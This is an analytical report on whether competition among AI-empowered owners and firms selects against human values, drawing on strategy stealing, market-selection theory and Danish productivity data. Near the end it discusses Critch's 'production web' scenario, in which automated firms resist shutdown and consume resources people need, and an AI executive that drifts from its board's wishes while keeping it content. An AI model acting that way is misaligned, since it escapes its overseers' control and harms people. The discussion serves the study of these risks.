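Christiano worries most that people may be unable to build AI that pursues their goals. Obedient AI rules out that failure by definition. Most of the other failures remain possible, including institutions that pursue their own agendas, which this report discusses later with firms.

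Some of these failures change what owners want, so they belong to the transmission term. Values drift from one generation to the next. An obedient AI that serves "whatever Paul wants" also changes its aim whenever Paul does, so a rival who can persuade Paul to want something else doesn't need to defeat the AI. Persuasion can also favor simple ideologies, if people are easier to win over to them than to subtle ones.

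Other failures to copy the strategy affect growth. A callous rival can threaten owners who care about living people with an engineered plague, because they would lose something the rival does not value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that better technology for blackmail would favour callous groups, because a group that values many lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them. In Christiano's version, a faction with 1% of resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the holders of the other 99% cannot copy the threat. Owners with simple, explicit goals may also find it easier to pool their resources than people who have not yet worked out what they want.

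Recklessness is harder to assess. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even if the world avoids catastrophe, the most reckless companies and countries grow faster because they trade safety for speed. Christiano is less concerned, at least about extinction, because it seems much easier to cause deliberately than by accident.

The last failure on the list is that people want things besides long-run influence. If AI systems with 1% of resources invest everything in the future, while humans invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems end up with nearly 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority could reverse by taxing savers. He is more worried about scruples over how to acquire resources. He thinks strong scruples probably break the assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

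In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value. He also argued that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the user's real goals with full skill, and that one common mistake is failing to understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he had in mind a broad instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence and keep the owner in control of it. How well obedient AI competes therefore depends on how much its owner delegates, since an owner who insists on picking shares personally, for example, is limited by their own judgment.

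### Values that favour growth itself

In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) starts from a world where AI does nearly all the work. He distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard provides the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Human values could therefore do well even if human workers could no longer compete.

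Carlsmith thinks discussions of ruthless competition often confuse arms races with failures of strategy stealing. In an arms race, both sides would rather both have smaller arsenals, so both would gain from a treaty that each could trust. In the Price equation, a symmetrical arms race lowers $\bar w$ but leaves the covariance between values and growth at zero, because everyone wastes resources at the same rate. When strategy stealing fails, growth covaries with values. A treaty is then much harder to get, because the winning side may like the outcome.

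His extreme case is a "locust-like" value system, whose holder wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a whole galaxy makes the journey to the next one 1% faster. An owner who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people won't burn it, and neither will one who wants to fill it with paper clips, so those two could agree to leave galaxies intact. An owner with locust-like values can't join that agreement, because they want to burn the galaxy.

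Whether locusts would win depends on the physics of space travel and warfare. A commenter on the published talk estimates about an 80% chance that defence beats attack in space, so that letting locusts compete freely would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is struck by how confident people are on this subject. He also concedes that the argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can search all possible value systems for the one that does best against his own. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and there may likewise be no overall ranking of competitors.

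The milder version seems more relevant to owners alive today. Carlsmith describes a gradient in which anyone who begins to value money or market share for its own sake gains a slight edge over someone who wants them as a means. The average owner can drift that way even if no owner is a locust. He concludes that the best futures probably require constraining competition a good deal, and he finds this frightening because a body strong enough to ban a value system could also impose tyranny or stagnation.

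Beren Millidge (2025), in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, doubts that competition erodes values. Human kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats evolved under harsh competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight each other. On this view, some of the values people cherish covary positively with growth. Millidge says this depends on conditions such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory for reputations, and admits that AI could undermine several of them. An agent that can calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it also has no need for a rule against betrayal.

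The argument is most convincing for kindness towards useful partners. Carlsmith points out that people are often not nice to the weak, and an owner who supports people with nothing to trade gets no business in return. When an audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, he answered that markets meet people's demands in proportion to their wealth.

### Compete now, spend later

Futurists disagree about whether owners' values will eventually stop affecting how fast they grow. The main argument that they will is that an owner with enough foresight can see that spending now reduces its influence later, so it can save as much as the most single-minded accumulator and spend once the competition is over. This could work even against locusts. A space probe with an instruction to create happy lives, but only once there is nowhere left to expand, is hardly slower than a probe without one,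 since the instruction takes up almost no room.

To see what patience is worth, take two owners who start with equal capital and whose AI systems each earn 10% a year. The first spends 4% of its capital on people every year and the second spends 1%, so their capital grows by 6% and 9%. After 50 years the first owner's share of their joint capital is

$$\frac{1.06^{50}}{1.06^{50}+1.09^{50}} = \frac{18.4}{18.4+74.4} \approx 0.20$$

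The selection term is tiny in any one year. It lowers average spending from 2.5% of capital to 2.48% in the first year, but by year 50 the average is down to 1.6%. By then the second owner is so much richer that its 1% is about as much money as the first owner's 4%.

Suppose the first owner considers other policies while the second continues as before. The table gives everything in units of one owner's starting capital.

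| First owner's policy | Capital after 50 years | Share of joint capital | Spent on people in first 10 years | Spent on people in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 4% a year | 18.4 | 20% | 0.53 | 11.6 |
| Spend 1% a year | 74.4 | 50% | 0.15 | 8.2 |
| Spend nothing | 117.4 | 61% | 0 | 0 |
| Put half in a fund for people, let the rest grow | 58.7 | 44% | 0.50 | 2.5 |

The first owner can keep its share at one half by copying the second owner's policy. It could then give away 56 units in year 50 and still have the 18.4 that it would have had under its original policy. But people who need help early would get less than a third as much in the first ten years. The generous owner would outgrow its rival if it spent nothing, so selection in this example acts only against generosity that can't wait, such as treating the patients now in hospital, and not against generosity that can be postponed,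 such as building a splendid civilisation in a thousand years.

The last row comes closest to Christiano's one-time loss. The fund also earns 10%, pays out the same amount every year and runs out after fifty years. Setting it up cuts the owner's competing capital to a third of the total at once, but from then on that capital grows faster than the second owner's. The loss compounds only if the owner keeps drawing on the competing capital. However, the payments never rise, so people receive far less over the fifty years than they would from 4% of a growing fortune.

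Owners can't postpone scruples about how they make money. An owner who thinks hidden fees are wrong would violate that scruple by charging them for fifty years, even if he stopped afterwards. Patience therefore keeps values about how to use resources from affecting growth, but values about how to acquire them still affect it.

Patience also has to last as long as the competition does. If the first owner goes back to spending 4% in year 50 and the competition continues, its share will be 20% again by year 100. But an owner who always postpones is, in practice, an accumulator, so the strategy works only if there is some point after which falling behind no longer matters. Competition in space may reach such a point, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a finite number of galaxies permanently out of reach, but an ordinary economy has no obvious equivalent.

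Until then, the plan has to survive changes of mind and changes of owner. Suppose many owners copy the 1% policy, meaning to give later, but 2% of them abandon the plan each year because they die and their heirs disagree, or because they have grown used to being rich. After 50 years, only 36% still follow it. They hold 18% of total capital, slightly less than the 20% the whole group would have held by spending 4% all along (assuming that steady givers don't also drop out). The two policies break even at an annual dropout rate of about 1.8%. Above that rate, deferral loses more through transmission than it gains through selection.

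Obedient AI can store an instruction for centuries without a copying error, but by definition it serves its present owner, so an heir can cancel the instruction. Binding the heirs would take a trust or some other arrangement that they can't override, and a careful owner would have to pay for checks on it. Carlsmith lists this expense among the asymmetries, since owners who don't care what their successors want can avoid it.

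### Which investors survive

Economists have studied a formal version of this contest for decades. They originally asked whether markets drive out irrational investors, an idea called the market selection hypothesis. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in complete markets, survival depends only on traders' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. A market is complete if traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome, such as a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise.

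The survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) gives a simple case. Each trader has a discount factor $\beta$, the weight it puts on satisfaction next period relative to this one. With logarithmic utility, a trader spends a fraction $1-\beta$ of its wealth each period and invests the rest across the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. If all traders are equally patient, wealth shares then change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. Each trader's old share corresponds to the prior probability, and the probability it assigned to the actual outcome corresponds to the likelihood.

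If the true probability of outcome $s$ is $p_s$ and trader $i$ believes it is $p_{i,s}$, the trader's survival index is

$$\log\beta_i - \sum_s p_s \log\frac{p_s}{p_{i,s}}$$

The sum, known as relative entropy, is zero when beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, its consumption falls towards zero, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk.

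Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. A trader who spends 4% of its wealth each period and correctly believes that a coin is fair has an index of −0.041. Another who spends 1% and thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time has an index of −0.030, so it survives and the first trader vanishes. The patient trader would lose its advantage only if it thought the chance of heads was more than 62%.

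If obedient AI gives every owner equally good forecasts, the second term will be the same for everyone and patience alone will determine which owners survive. Spending on hospitals and spending on yachts both count as consumption in the theorem, so a philanthropist and a playboy with the same discount factor and beliefs have the same prospects, and a patient philanthropist outlasts an impatient miser. This agrees with the strategy-stealing assumption about the content of values but contradicts it about timing, because impatient owners lose out to patient ones.

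Shares can be unstable even when indices are equal. If several traders tie for the highest index but hold different beliefs, their relative wealth follows a random walk. Blume and Easley show that many of these traders will each repeatedly come arbitrarily close to owning everything. Initial shares persist only if owners make the same bets and are equally patient.

In 1991 the economist Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that investors who take too much risk could thrive as a group even though almost every one of them fails. Suppose each reckless owner's capital is multiplied every year by either 1.7 or 0.5, with equal chances and independently of the others. The average growth is 10%, but a typical reckless owner loses about 8% a year, because one good year and one bad year leave it with 85% of its capital. With enough such owners, a few long winning streaks raise the group's total capital,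 and a one-year Price equation would show selection for recklessness. Blume and Easley reply in their survey that in any finite group the winning streaks eventually end and the group's share goes to zero. The rewards for recklessness may therefore be temporary, unless new reckless owners keep arriving.

These results assume that total resources stay bounded. In a growing economy, traders' dislike of uneven consumption also matters. Those who want smooth consumption spend more today because they expect to be richer tomorrow, so they act as if they were less patient. In Blume and Easley's formula, utility is proportional to $c^\delta/\delta$, where $c$ is consumption and a higher $\delta$ means less concern for smoothness, and the survival index gains a term equal to $\delta$ times the log of the growth factor. At 10% growth, a difference of about 1/3 in $\delta$ offsets the gap between spending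 4% and spending 1%. This preference will matter more if AI makes the economy grow faster.

Incomplete markets can reverse the result on beliefs. In one of the survey's examples, two equally patient traders can buy only one asset. One correctly believes that each unit invested will return 2, and the other believes it will return 3. The optimist saves more because of the higher expected return, and the accurate trader's share of the traders' combined wealth falls from a half in period 1 to 2.5% in period 10. The accurate trader could profit by betting against the optimist's belief, but no available asset allows that bet. According to an earlier version of the 2006 paper (2002), pessimism can have the same effect, since with some utility functions people save more when they expect poor returns.

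Access to markets differs from completeness. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) study traders who can buy different sets of assets. In their model, everyone survives, including traders shut out of some investments, if all have the same correct beliefs and the same patience, and if the sets are nested, meaning that each trader can buy everything that any more restricted trader can.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect patience and access to favour the same people. The rich tend to save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In the past, capital's need for workers limited this, because hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, and wages rise. Full automation would remove that limit. In Patel's summary, the descendants of the "most patient and sophisticated" AI investors will control all the galaxies. According to Economic Forces' *Will AI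 Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Trammell and Patel's remedy is a global progressive tax on capital. This resembles Christiano's tax on savers. In the two-owner example, a 3% annual levy on the second owner's capital would keep each owner's share at one half.

These conclusions are theoretical and concern the very long run. At spending rates of 4% and 1%, the more generous owner still has a fifth of the joint capital after 50 years and takes about 165 years to fall to 1%. Wars, taxes and quarrelling heirs have broken up many fortunes in less time.

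### When the owner is the right unit

The models treat the individual owner as the thing that grows, which is reasonable only under three conditions. Owners have to keep their aims long enough for selection to outweigh changes of mind, as the 1.8% dropout rate illustrates. An owner's growth also has to depend mainly on its own policy. The restrained partner in firm B fails this condition, because it would have grown much faster in firm A. An investor whose returns depended mostly on which country it lived in would fail it too. The owner also has to control the resources held in its name. If a company spends its profits on its own expansion, a shareholder becomes richer on paper but no better able to pursue their own aims.

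Even then, preferences matter to the market only through the behaviour they produce, as Blume and Easley note. They compare decision rules to phenotypes, the characteristics an organism displays. Market selection affects a miser and a patient altruist equally if they hold the same portfolio. It therefore acts on owners' values only where those values influence saving, betting or scruples.

The remaining condition is about speed. Blume and Easley leave imitation out of their models partly because they think that people in developed financial markets learn from each other much more slowly than they trade, so most of the change comes from wealth moving between traders. They expect the opposite in a small, slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, where a good idea can spread through town before many houses are sold. Obedient AI could make other markets more like Ithaca's, because an owner's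 AI might work out a rival's investment policy and adopt it overnight. We could then learn as little from growth rates about what had spread as we could in the case of the freight companies' route planner.

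## Firms and industries: Danish productivity from 1992 to 2010

Companies, unlike most private fortunes, have good records showing how much change comes from resources moving between competitors and how much from competitors changing themselves. Statistical offices count firms' staff and output every year, which supplies the two snapshots the Price equation needs. Economists have studied labour productivity, the value a firm adds per worker, more than any other trait. Most theories of competition predict that markets favour productive firms, because such firms can undercut their rivals or earn more to invest. If spending on human welfare slows a firm's growth only by making it less productive, the link between that spending and growth should be no stronger than the link between productivity and growth.

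Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, quote their colleague Stanley Metcalfe's remark that economists have often used the Price equation without knowing it, and add that mainstream studies of productivity use equivalent formulas. They call the variance of a trait the fuel of selection, because selection uses up variety and stops unless innovation supplies more. In biology, the effect of selection is usually many times larger than that of changes within members, but in studies of firms it is often the smaller of the two. Andersen and Holm suspect that this is partly because economists count firms when they should count routines, and so record a firm's switch to a better routine as learning rather than selection. They also think that managers often change course in response to competition, so some of what looks like learning is an indirect effect of selection.

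### Five terms

In *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, Holm (2014) applied a two-level Price equation to Danish firms with at least eight full-time employees. The data cover more than 90% of private-sector employment in the 1990s and about 80% after 2000, but exclude farming, finance and utilities. The groups are narrowly defined industries, 300 in the first period and 361 in the second. Holm measured a firm's size by its employment, so fitness here is employment growth.

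Let $q_g$ be industry $g$'s share of all employees and $q_{ig}$ firm $i$'s share of the employees in its industry, with primes for the end of the period as before. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta\bar z ={}& \sum_g \Delta q_g\,(z_g-\bar z) && \text{industry selection}\\
&+ \sum_g q_g' \sum_{i\in C_g} \Delta q_{ig}\,(z_{ig}-z_g) && \text{firm selection}\\
&+ \sum_g q_g' \sum_{i\in C_g} q_{ig}'\,\Delta z_{ig} && \text{learning}\\
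&+ \sum_g q_g' \sum_{i\in N_g} q_{ig}'\,(z_{ig}'-z_g) && \text{entry}\\
&- \sum_g q_g' \sum_{i\in X_g} q_{ig}\,(z_{ig}-z_g) && \text{exit}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $C_g$, $N_g$ and $X_g$ are the continuing, new and exiting firms in the industry. Industry selection is the between-group term. It is positive if workers move into industries with above-average productivity. Firm selection is the within-group term for firms that last the whole period, and learning is the transmission term. Entry is the extra term for firms without predecessors. Exit belongs to selection in Price's sense, since a firm that closes has a fitness of zero, but economists usually list it separately.

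With only one level, this is almost exactly the standard method of Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*. The one difference is that they divide learning into two parts:

$$q_i'\,\Delta z_i = q_i\,\Delta z_i + \Delta q_i\,\Delta z_i$$

The first part is how much productivity would have changed if every firm had kept its share of workers. The second part, the cross effect, is negative if firms that become more productive tend to lose share.

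| | 1992–1999: points | Share of growth | 2000–2010: points | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry selection | −0.76 | −22% | 3.34 | 15% |
| Firm selection | 2.19 | 64% | 4.86 | 22% |
| Learning | −0.22 | −6% | 6.89 | 30% |
| Entry | 1.18 | 34% | 6.28 | 28% |
| Exit | 1.03 | 30% | 1.23 | 5% |
| Productivity growth | 3.42% | | 22.61% | |

In the 1990s, competition within industries accounted for nearly all of the growth in productivity. Firm selection and exit together made up 94% of it, while surviving firms became slightly less productive on average. After 2000, learning was the largest term. Firm selection contributed more than twice as many percentage points as in the 1990s, but its share fell by two-thirds because total growth was much higher. Shares are especially misleading when growth is slow. Productivity rose by only 0.81% between 1993 and 1997, and firm selection accounted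 for 231% of that growth and industry selection for −243%.

Including the industry level corrects a mistake in one-level accounts. The best estate agency in Denmark may add less value per worker than the average firm, because estate agency needs many workers and little machinery. If it grows, the firm selection term in a one-level account falls, even though the agency has outcompeted every rival. For the 1990s, when work was moving from manufacturing into services, ignoring industries lowers that term from 2.19 to 1.81 points.

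Industries are poor candidates for the unit of selection, even though the industry term is not zero. Holm points out that workers move between industries because of changes in demand and relative prices, rather than competition between industries. In the 1990s the industry term was negative partly because the highly productive dairy and meat industries shrank. After 2000 it was positive partly because pharmaceutical companies grew and furniture makers declined, though the two do not compete for customers.

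### Long and short accounts

Holm also divided the years from 2000 to 2008 into shorter periods, did the accounting for each and added up the results. Productivity grew by 16.80% in total, no matter how the years are divided.

| | Industry selection | Firm selection | Learning | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period of eight years | 1.06 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.92 | 1.17 |
| Two periods of four years | −0.05 | 8.46 | 3.21 | 1.92 | 3.25 |
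| Four periods of two years | 0.59 | 9.22 | 2.46 | 0.51 | 4.02 |
| Eight periods of one year | 0.17 | 17.19 | −3.67 | −1.07 | 4.18 |

Firm selection accounts for either 28% of productivity growth or slightly more than all of it, depending on the length of the period measured. Holm suggests this is because a firm's productivity in 2000 may predict its growth in 2001 well but not its growth in 2007. The effect of entry also changes sign with the period, because new firms usually start below their industry's average productivity. They lower productivity when it is measured over one year, but by the end of eight years the weakest have closed and the effect of entry is positive.

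Temporary swings in staffing may also add to the yearly figures. Suppose two firms each have ten employees, and each employee adds 10 units of value. In the first year one firm loses two employees but still adds 100 units, so its productivity rises to 12.5. In the second year it fills the vacancies, and its productivity returns to 10. Nothing has changed over the two years, so all the terms in a two-year account are zero. But in the yearly accounts, the rehiring counts as selection because the more productive firm gained workers. The yearly terms sum to +0.14 for selection and −0.14 for learning.

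Selection also varied with the business cycle. In the yearly accounts, firm selection contributed 11.56 points in the stagnant years from 2000 to 2003, 4.52 in the expansion from 2003 to 2007 and 3.20 in the contraction that followed. Holm suggests that an expansion gives firms room to experiment, while a sudden contraction can hurt even well-run firms, but calls this somewhat speculative. If this explanation is right, a costly policy adopted in good years may face little selection until growth slows.

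### A correlation of 0.03

Between 2007 and 2010, the correlation between a Danish firm's productivity and its later growth was only 0.03. Yet in Holm's one-level accounts, selection makes up 83% of the change in productivity over the same three years.

Both figures can be right because a correlation leaves out how much firms differ. Write $r$ for the correlation, and $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_z$ for the standard deviations of growth and productivity. As a fraction of average productivity, the selection term is

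$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w\,\bar z} = r\cdot\frac{\sigma_w}{\bar w}\cdot\frac{\sigma_z}{\bar z}$$

Productivity rose by 4.95% over the three years, and 83% of that rise is about 4.1%. With $r$ at 0.03, the other two factors must multiply to about 1.4, as they would if, for example, each standard deviation were about 1.2 times the corresponding average. Spreads this wide are possible when a few firms are far more productive than the rest and a few grow many times over.

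In a simple linear forecast, productivity would explain less than a tenth of 1% of the variation in firms' growth, so it would be almost useless for predicting which firms would grow most. The correlation between firms' ranks was higher, at 0.18, which suggests that a few extreme firms obscured a modest general tendency. The weak linear relationship still shifted the average because the firms differed so much. A trait that barely affects any one firm's prospects, such as a small difference in how firms instruct their AI, could also shift the average, but only if firms varied widely in it.

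### Weak selection in larger economies

Evidence from larger economies suggests that selection for productivity is weak. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, workers moving between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, −1% in Germany, 6% in Britain and 9% in the United States. They had expected more selection in Britain and the United States, where markets are freer, but did not find it.

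They then tested directly whether productive firms grow faster. In the median industry in each country, productivity accounted for between 14% and 19% of the variation in sales growth. Almost all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms that had just improved tended to grow, but those that had long been more productive than their rivals had hardly any advantage. Sales growth may also partly explain the improvements, since a firm that sells more with the same staff becomes more productive by definition.

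Dosi and colleagues suggest that one reason is that their industries are too broad. Fiat's small cars do not compete with Ferraris, so comparing the two companies' productivity does little to predict which will gain customers. But an improvement at Fiat can take sales from other makers of small cars. Dosi and colleagues also think that growth depends on each firm's ambitions, finances and routines, which standard data do not include.

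Profits seem to matter even less than productivity, at least for young firms. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed American companies founded in 2004 through their first eight years. Growth was again related more to changes in productivity than to its level, and profitability had a negligible role. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity explained little of the variation in survival.

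### Differences in bookkeeping

Estimates of the strength of selection differ partly because they treat the cross effect differently. *The fallacy in productivity decomposition* (Bruhn, Grebel and Nesta, 2023) reports average productivity growth of 2.18% a year in French manufacturing from 2010 to 2018. Firm selection contributed 0.55 points, or 25% of the total, and the cross effect contributed −0.60 points. The Price equation includes the cross effect in transmission. Dosi and colleagues divide it equally between selection and transmission. With these figures, that would reduce selection's share to about 11%, close to the 10% they found for France in the earlier period. Assigning the whole cross effect to selection would make selection slightly negative.

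All of these divisions add up, but the equal division has an advantage in yearly accounts. In the example of the firm with two vacancies, it gives zero for both selection and learning over the two years, because the second year exactly reverses the first. The cross effect may partly explain why Dosi and colleagues, who also added up yearly changes, found so much less selection than Holm did in the yearly Danish accounts. The countries, industries and price measures also differ, so the cross effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

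Logarithms cause a different problem. Economists often approximate the percentage growth of productivity by the change in its logarithm. Bruhn and colleagues give the example of two firms that each employ 10% of an industry's workers. One has a productivity of 50 and the other 150, the industry average is 100, and both firms improve by 10%. The first raises the industry average by 0.5% and the second by 1.5%, but in logarithms each appears to contribute 0.95%. An average of logarithms also corresponds to a geometric mean, which gives more influence to unproductive firms than the ordinary average does.

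When Bruhn and colleagues compared the two methods across narrowly defined French industries, the logarithmic accounts met their standard of accuracy in only 22% of cases, even with a 10% tolerance. For manufacturing as a whole in 2011, switching to logarithms changed the contribution of new firms from slightly positive to negative. But the average firm selection term was nearly the same, at 0.55 points in ordinary units and 0.54 in logarithms. Logarithms can therefore distort comparisons between industries or years, but they don't explain why selection looks weak in France.

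Reallocation plays a larger role under other methods. Foster, Grim and colleagues compared several approaches and found that reallocation contributed significantly to productivity growth in all of them, though the size of the contribution varied. Holm also cites a case in which selection accounted for 85% of the growth in labour productivity in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1982. The researchers measured size in hours worked, and selection was generally weak when they measured size by output or looked at ten-year changes.

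### Selection on several traits at once

A firm has many traits, and the average of a trait can rise even if the trait slows growth. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, call this confounded selection. Their method, which they took from biology, starts with a regression of relative growth on all the measured traits together, much as contextual analysis uses an owner's own restraint and the firm's average. The coefficient on each trait is its selection gradient, $\beta$. For two traits that firms do not change during the period,

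$$\Delta\bar z_1 = \beta_1\,\mathrm{Var}(z_1) + \beta_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_1,z_2)$$

The first part is direct selection on trait 1. The second is indirect selection, like the silver that came along with the gold in Price's ore samples.

Holm and colleagues simulated 100 firms with three traits. The first trait slowed growth and the other two sped it up. The first two traits had a correlation of 0.95. In one run, direct selection lowered the average of the first trait by 0.53. The trait's correlation with the second trait raised the average by 0.50, and a chance correlation with the third raised it by another 0.11. The average therefore rose by 0.08, even though the trait slowed growth.

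Suppose that companies that spend more on human welfare also attract better engineers, who get more out of the same AI. Both traits are scaled to have a variance of 1. If welfare spending has a gradient of −0.2, skill with AI has a gradient of 0.3 and their correlation is 0.8, average welfare spending rises by 0.04 per period. Any one company would still grow faster if it cut the spending and kept its engineers. If a new AI system then made every company equally skilled, the second part of the formula would disappear, and average welfare spending would fall by 0.2 per period. Equal access to AI can thus lead to selection against a costly value that differences in skill had previously offset.

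Selection can also occur while the average stays constant. If companies that spend nothing on welfare lose their staff, and those that spend the most run out of money, both groups shrink and companies become more alike. Andersen and Holm call this stabilizing selection and detect it by applying the Price equation to the variance of the trait.

### Firms that use AI

The examples of owners assumed that spending money on other things slows growth. Profitable young companies did not grow noticeably faster than unprofitable ones, which gives reason to doubt that profit and growth are closely linked in practice. Holm mentions one explanation, that managers of productive firms may have goals other than growth. Obedient AI could reduce the effect of managers' goals. An owner who wanted growth above all could have AI reinvest every profit, without relying on managers who would prefer easier work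 or better perks. In that case, past data would lead us to underestimate how strongly markets will select against values that cost money. Owners with other aims could enforce them just as well, so firms might also come to differ more in their aims, which would increase the variation that selection acts on.

AI could also increase the share of change that comes from firms altering themselves, because a firm can install a competitor's AI system much faster than it can win over the competitor's customers. This share is already large in the studies by Dosi and colleagues, though in Denmark it was 30% in one decade and slightly negative in the other.

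The most recent evidence on AI and competition comes from *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft by Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026). They used job advertisements that ask for AI skills to estimate AI use by listed American companies. Between 2010 and 2018, industries with faster growth in AI use became more concentrated. Where AI use grew by one standard deviation more, the leading firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, the link between AI use and concentration almost disappeared. Markups, the margins of prices over costs, rose with AI use in both periods.

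Their model explains the change through a fixed cost of adopting AI, which at first only large, productive firms find worth paying. Better AI makes these firms more efficient, and they take sales from other firms. As AI improves further, smaller firms adopt it and win back some of those sales. Concentration in the model peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey put the American figure at about 18% around the start of 2026, so Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to reduce concentration. Because 15% and 18% are so close, a modest error in the model's parameters could reverse the forecast.

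If the trait is AI use, the early phase is selection, because users outgrow non-users, and adoption by smaller firms is transmission. Adoption need not weaken selection at once, because the variance of a yes-or-no trait is greatest when users hold half of all resources, and users in the same survey employed only about 32% of workers. The model cannot be used to calculate the two terms, because it compares economies in equilibrium and does not follow firms over time. It also predicts higher average markups if cheaper AI drives adoption. A company with a high markup can afford policies that a company with thin margins cannot, so selection against costly values might weaken even in an industry where AI spreads quickly.

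Anyone who repeats Holm's accounts for firms that use AI will need a measure of size other than employment. Suppose a company replaces half of its staff with AI and doubles its value added. Its fitness in the Danish accounts would be 0.5, the same as a company that lost half its business, and its fourfold rise in productivity would count as learning. Its fitness would be 2 if size were measured by value added.

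## Firms that replace people with AI

A firm can grow by doing things that harm its staff, customers or neighbours, and selection among firms then favours those things. Several writers argue that once AI does most of the work, competition could leave even the owners worse off. This is harder to see, because owners appoint the firm's managers and collect its profits, and an obedient AI does what they intend.

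### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about firms that replace people with AI. Companies adopt AI management assistants, and those closest to full automation close deals faster and negotiate more inventively. Soon, mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities are trading mainly with one another, and robot manufacturers that can build almost anything join them. This "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it, and board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies go on to use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and finally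 oxygen.

Critch attributes the disaster to competitive pressure to produce, not to any single person or machine. If one company holds back, others take its business. Critch calls this pressure a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries it out.

In the comments, Christiano asked at what point an obedient firm would stop serving its shareholders. Such a firm would also automate fully, join the web and invest as efficiently as its rivals. It could still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders asked, and if food or clean air ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity. Competition explains why firms produce and save so much, but not what they do with the savings. From this argument, which applies the strategy-stealing assumption to companies, Christiano concluded that the companies in the story must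 be disobedient and that the story is dangerous only to the extent that they are.

He also thought that caring about people costs very little growth. If savers on average save 99% of their income and one owner saves 95%, he estimated, that owner's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. The loss may be even smaller. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the owner keeps

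$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99\,-\,1} \approx 0.69$$

of the original share. Taxes, as Christiano pointed out, typically move far more than that from high savers to low savers.

Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive. At first it meets its board regularly to check that its decisions match the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, partly because antitrust law limits agreements between competitors.

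Christiano saw an AI executive that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants as a central example of misaligned AI. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding "very close to perfect" up to "perfect", since small errors multiply over a million decisions.

Under the strict definition of obedience, Christiano seems right about this executive. But the example also works without any disobedience. A board can knowingly give an order it would rather not give, because it would otherwise lose its customers. The AI follows the order exactly, and the owners get the best result available to them, but they would be better off if no board had given such an order. More obedient AI wouldn't help, because the harm comes from the orders.

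Others in the discussion thought the AI executives would probably make such a bargain. An obedient executive that foresaw the outcome would tell its board and start negotiating with other executives, who would have reached the same conclusion. Carl Shulman added that obedient advisers would also warn governments of the danger, and that governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons.

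Critch's second argument was about copying. Suppose two cultures both care about human welfare, but a subculture within the first cares only about efficient business, and its companies pull ahead. Members of the second culture also want influence, and the easiest way to get it is to invest in those companies or imitate them. Christiano asked why the subculture would pull ahead, since anyone can invest for growth and keep their own aims. One possible answer is Wei Dai's earlier suggestion that groups with uniform values waste less effort on bargaining among themselves. A researcher in such a group can share a discovery freely instead of negotiating a licence. Christiano didn't think this applied to the production web, because its firms compete for profit, and a firm that gave its discoveries to rivals would fall behind one that sold them.

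Neither Christiano nor Critch had data on firms, but their views can be put in terms of the Price equation. Christiano expects almost no covariance between a firm's growth and its owners' disregard for people. Critch expects a small covariance whose effects add up over time, plus a transmission term because other owners copy the successful ones.

Another commenter pointed out that a company's interests can differ from its shareholders' even without AI. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the air its shareholders breathe, by locking them in as customers and then overcharging them, or by ruining a rival whose shares they also own. An AI ordered to maximize the share price would do all of this, obeying the firm even though the firm's owners might have wanted something else.

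### Personal AI against corporate AI

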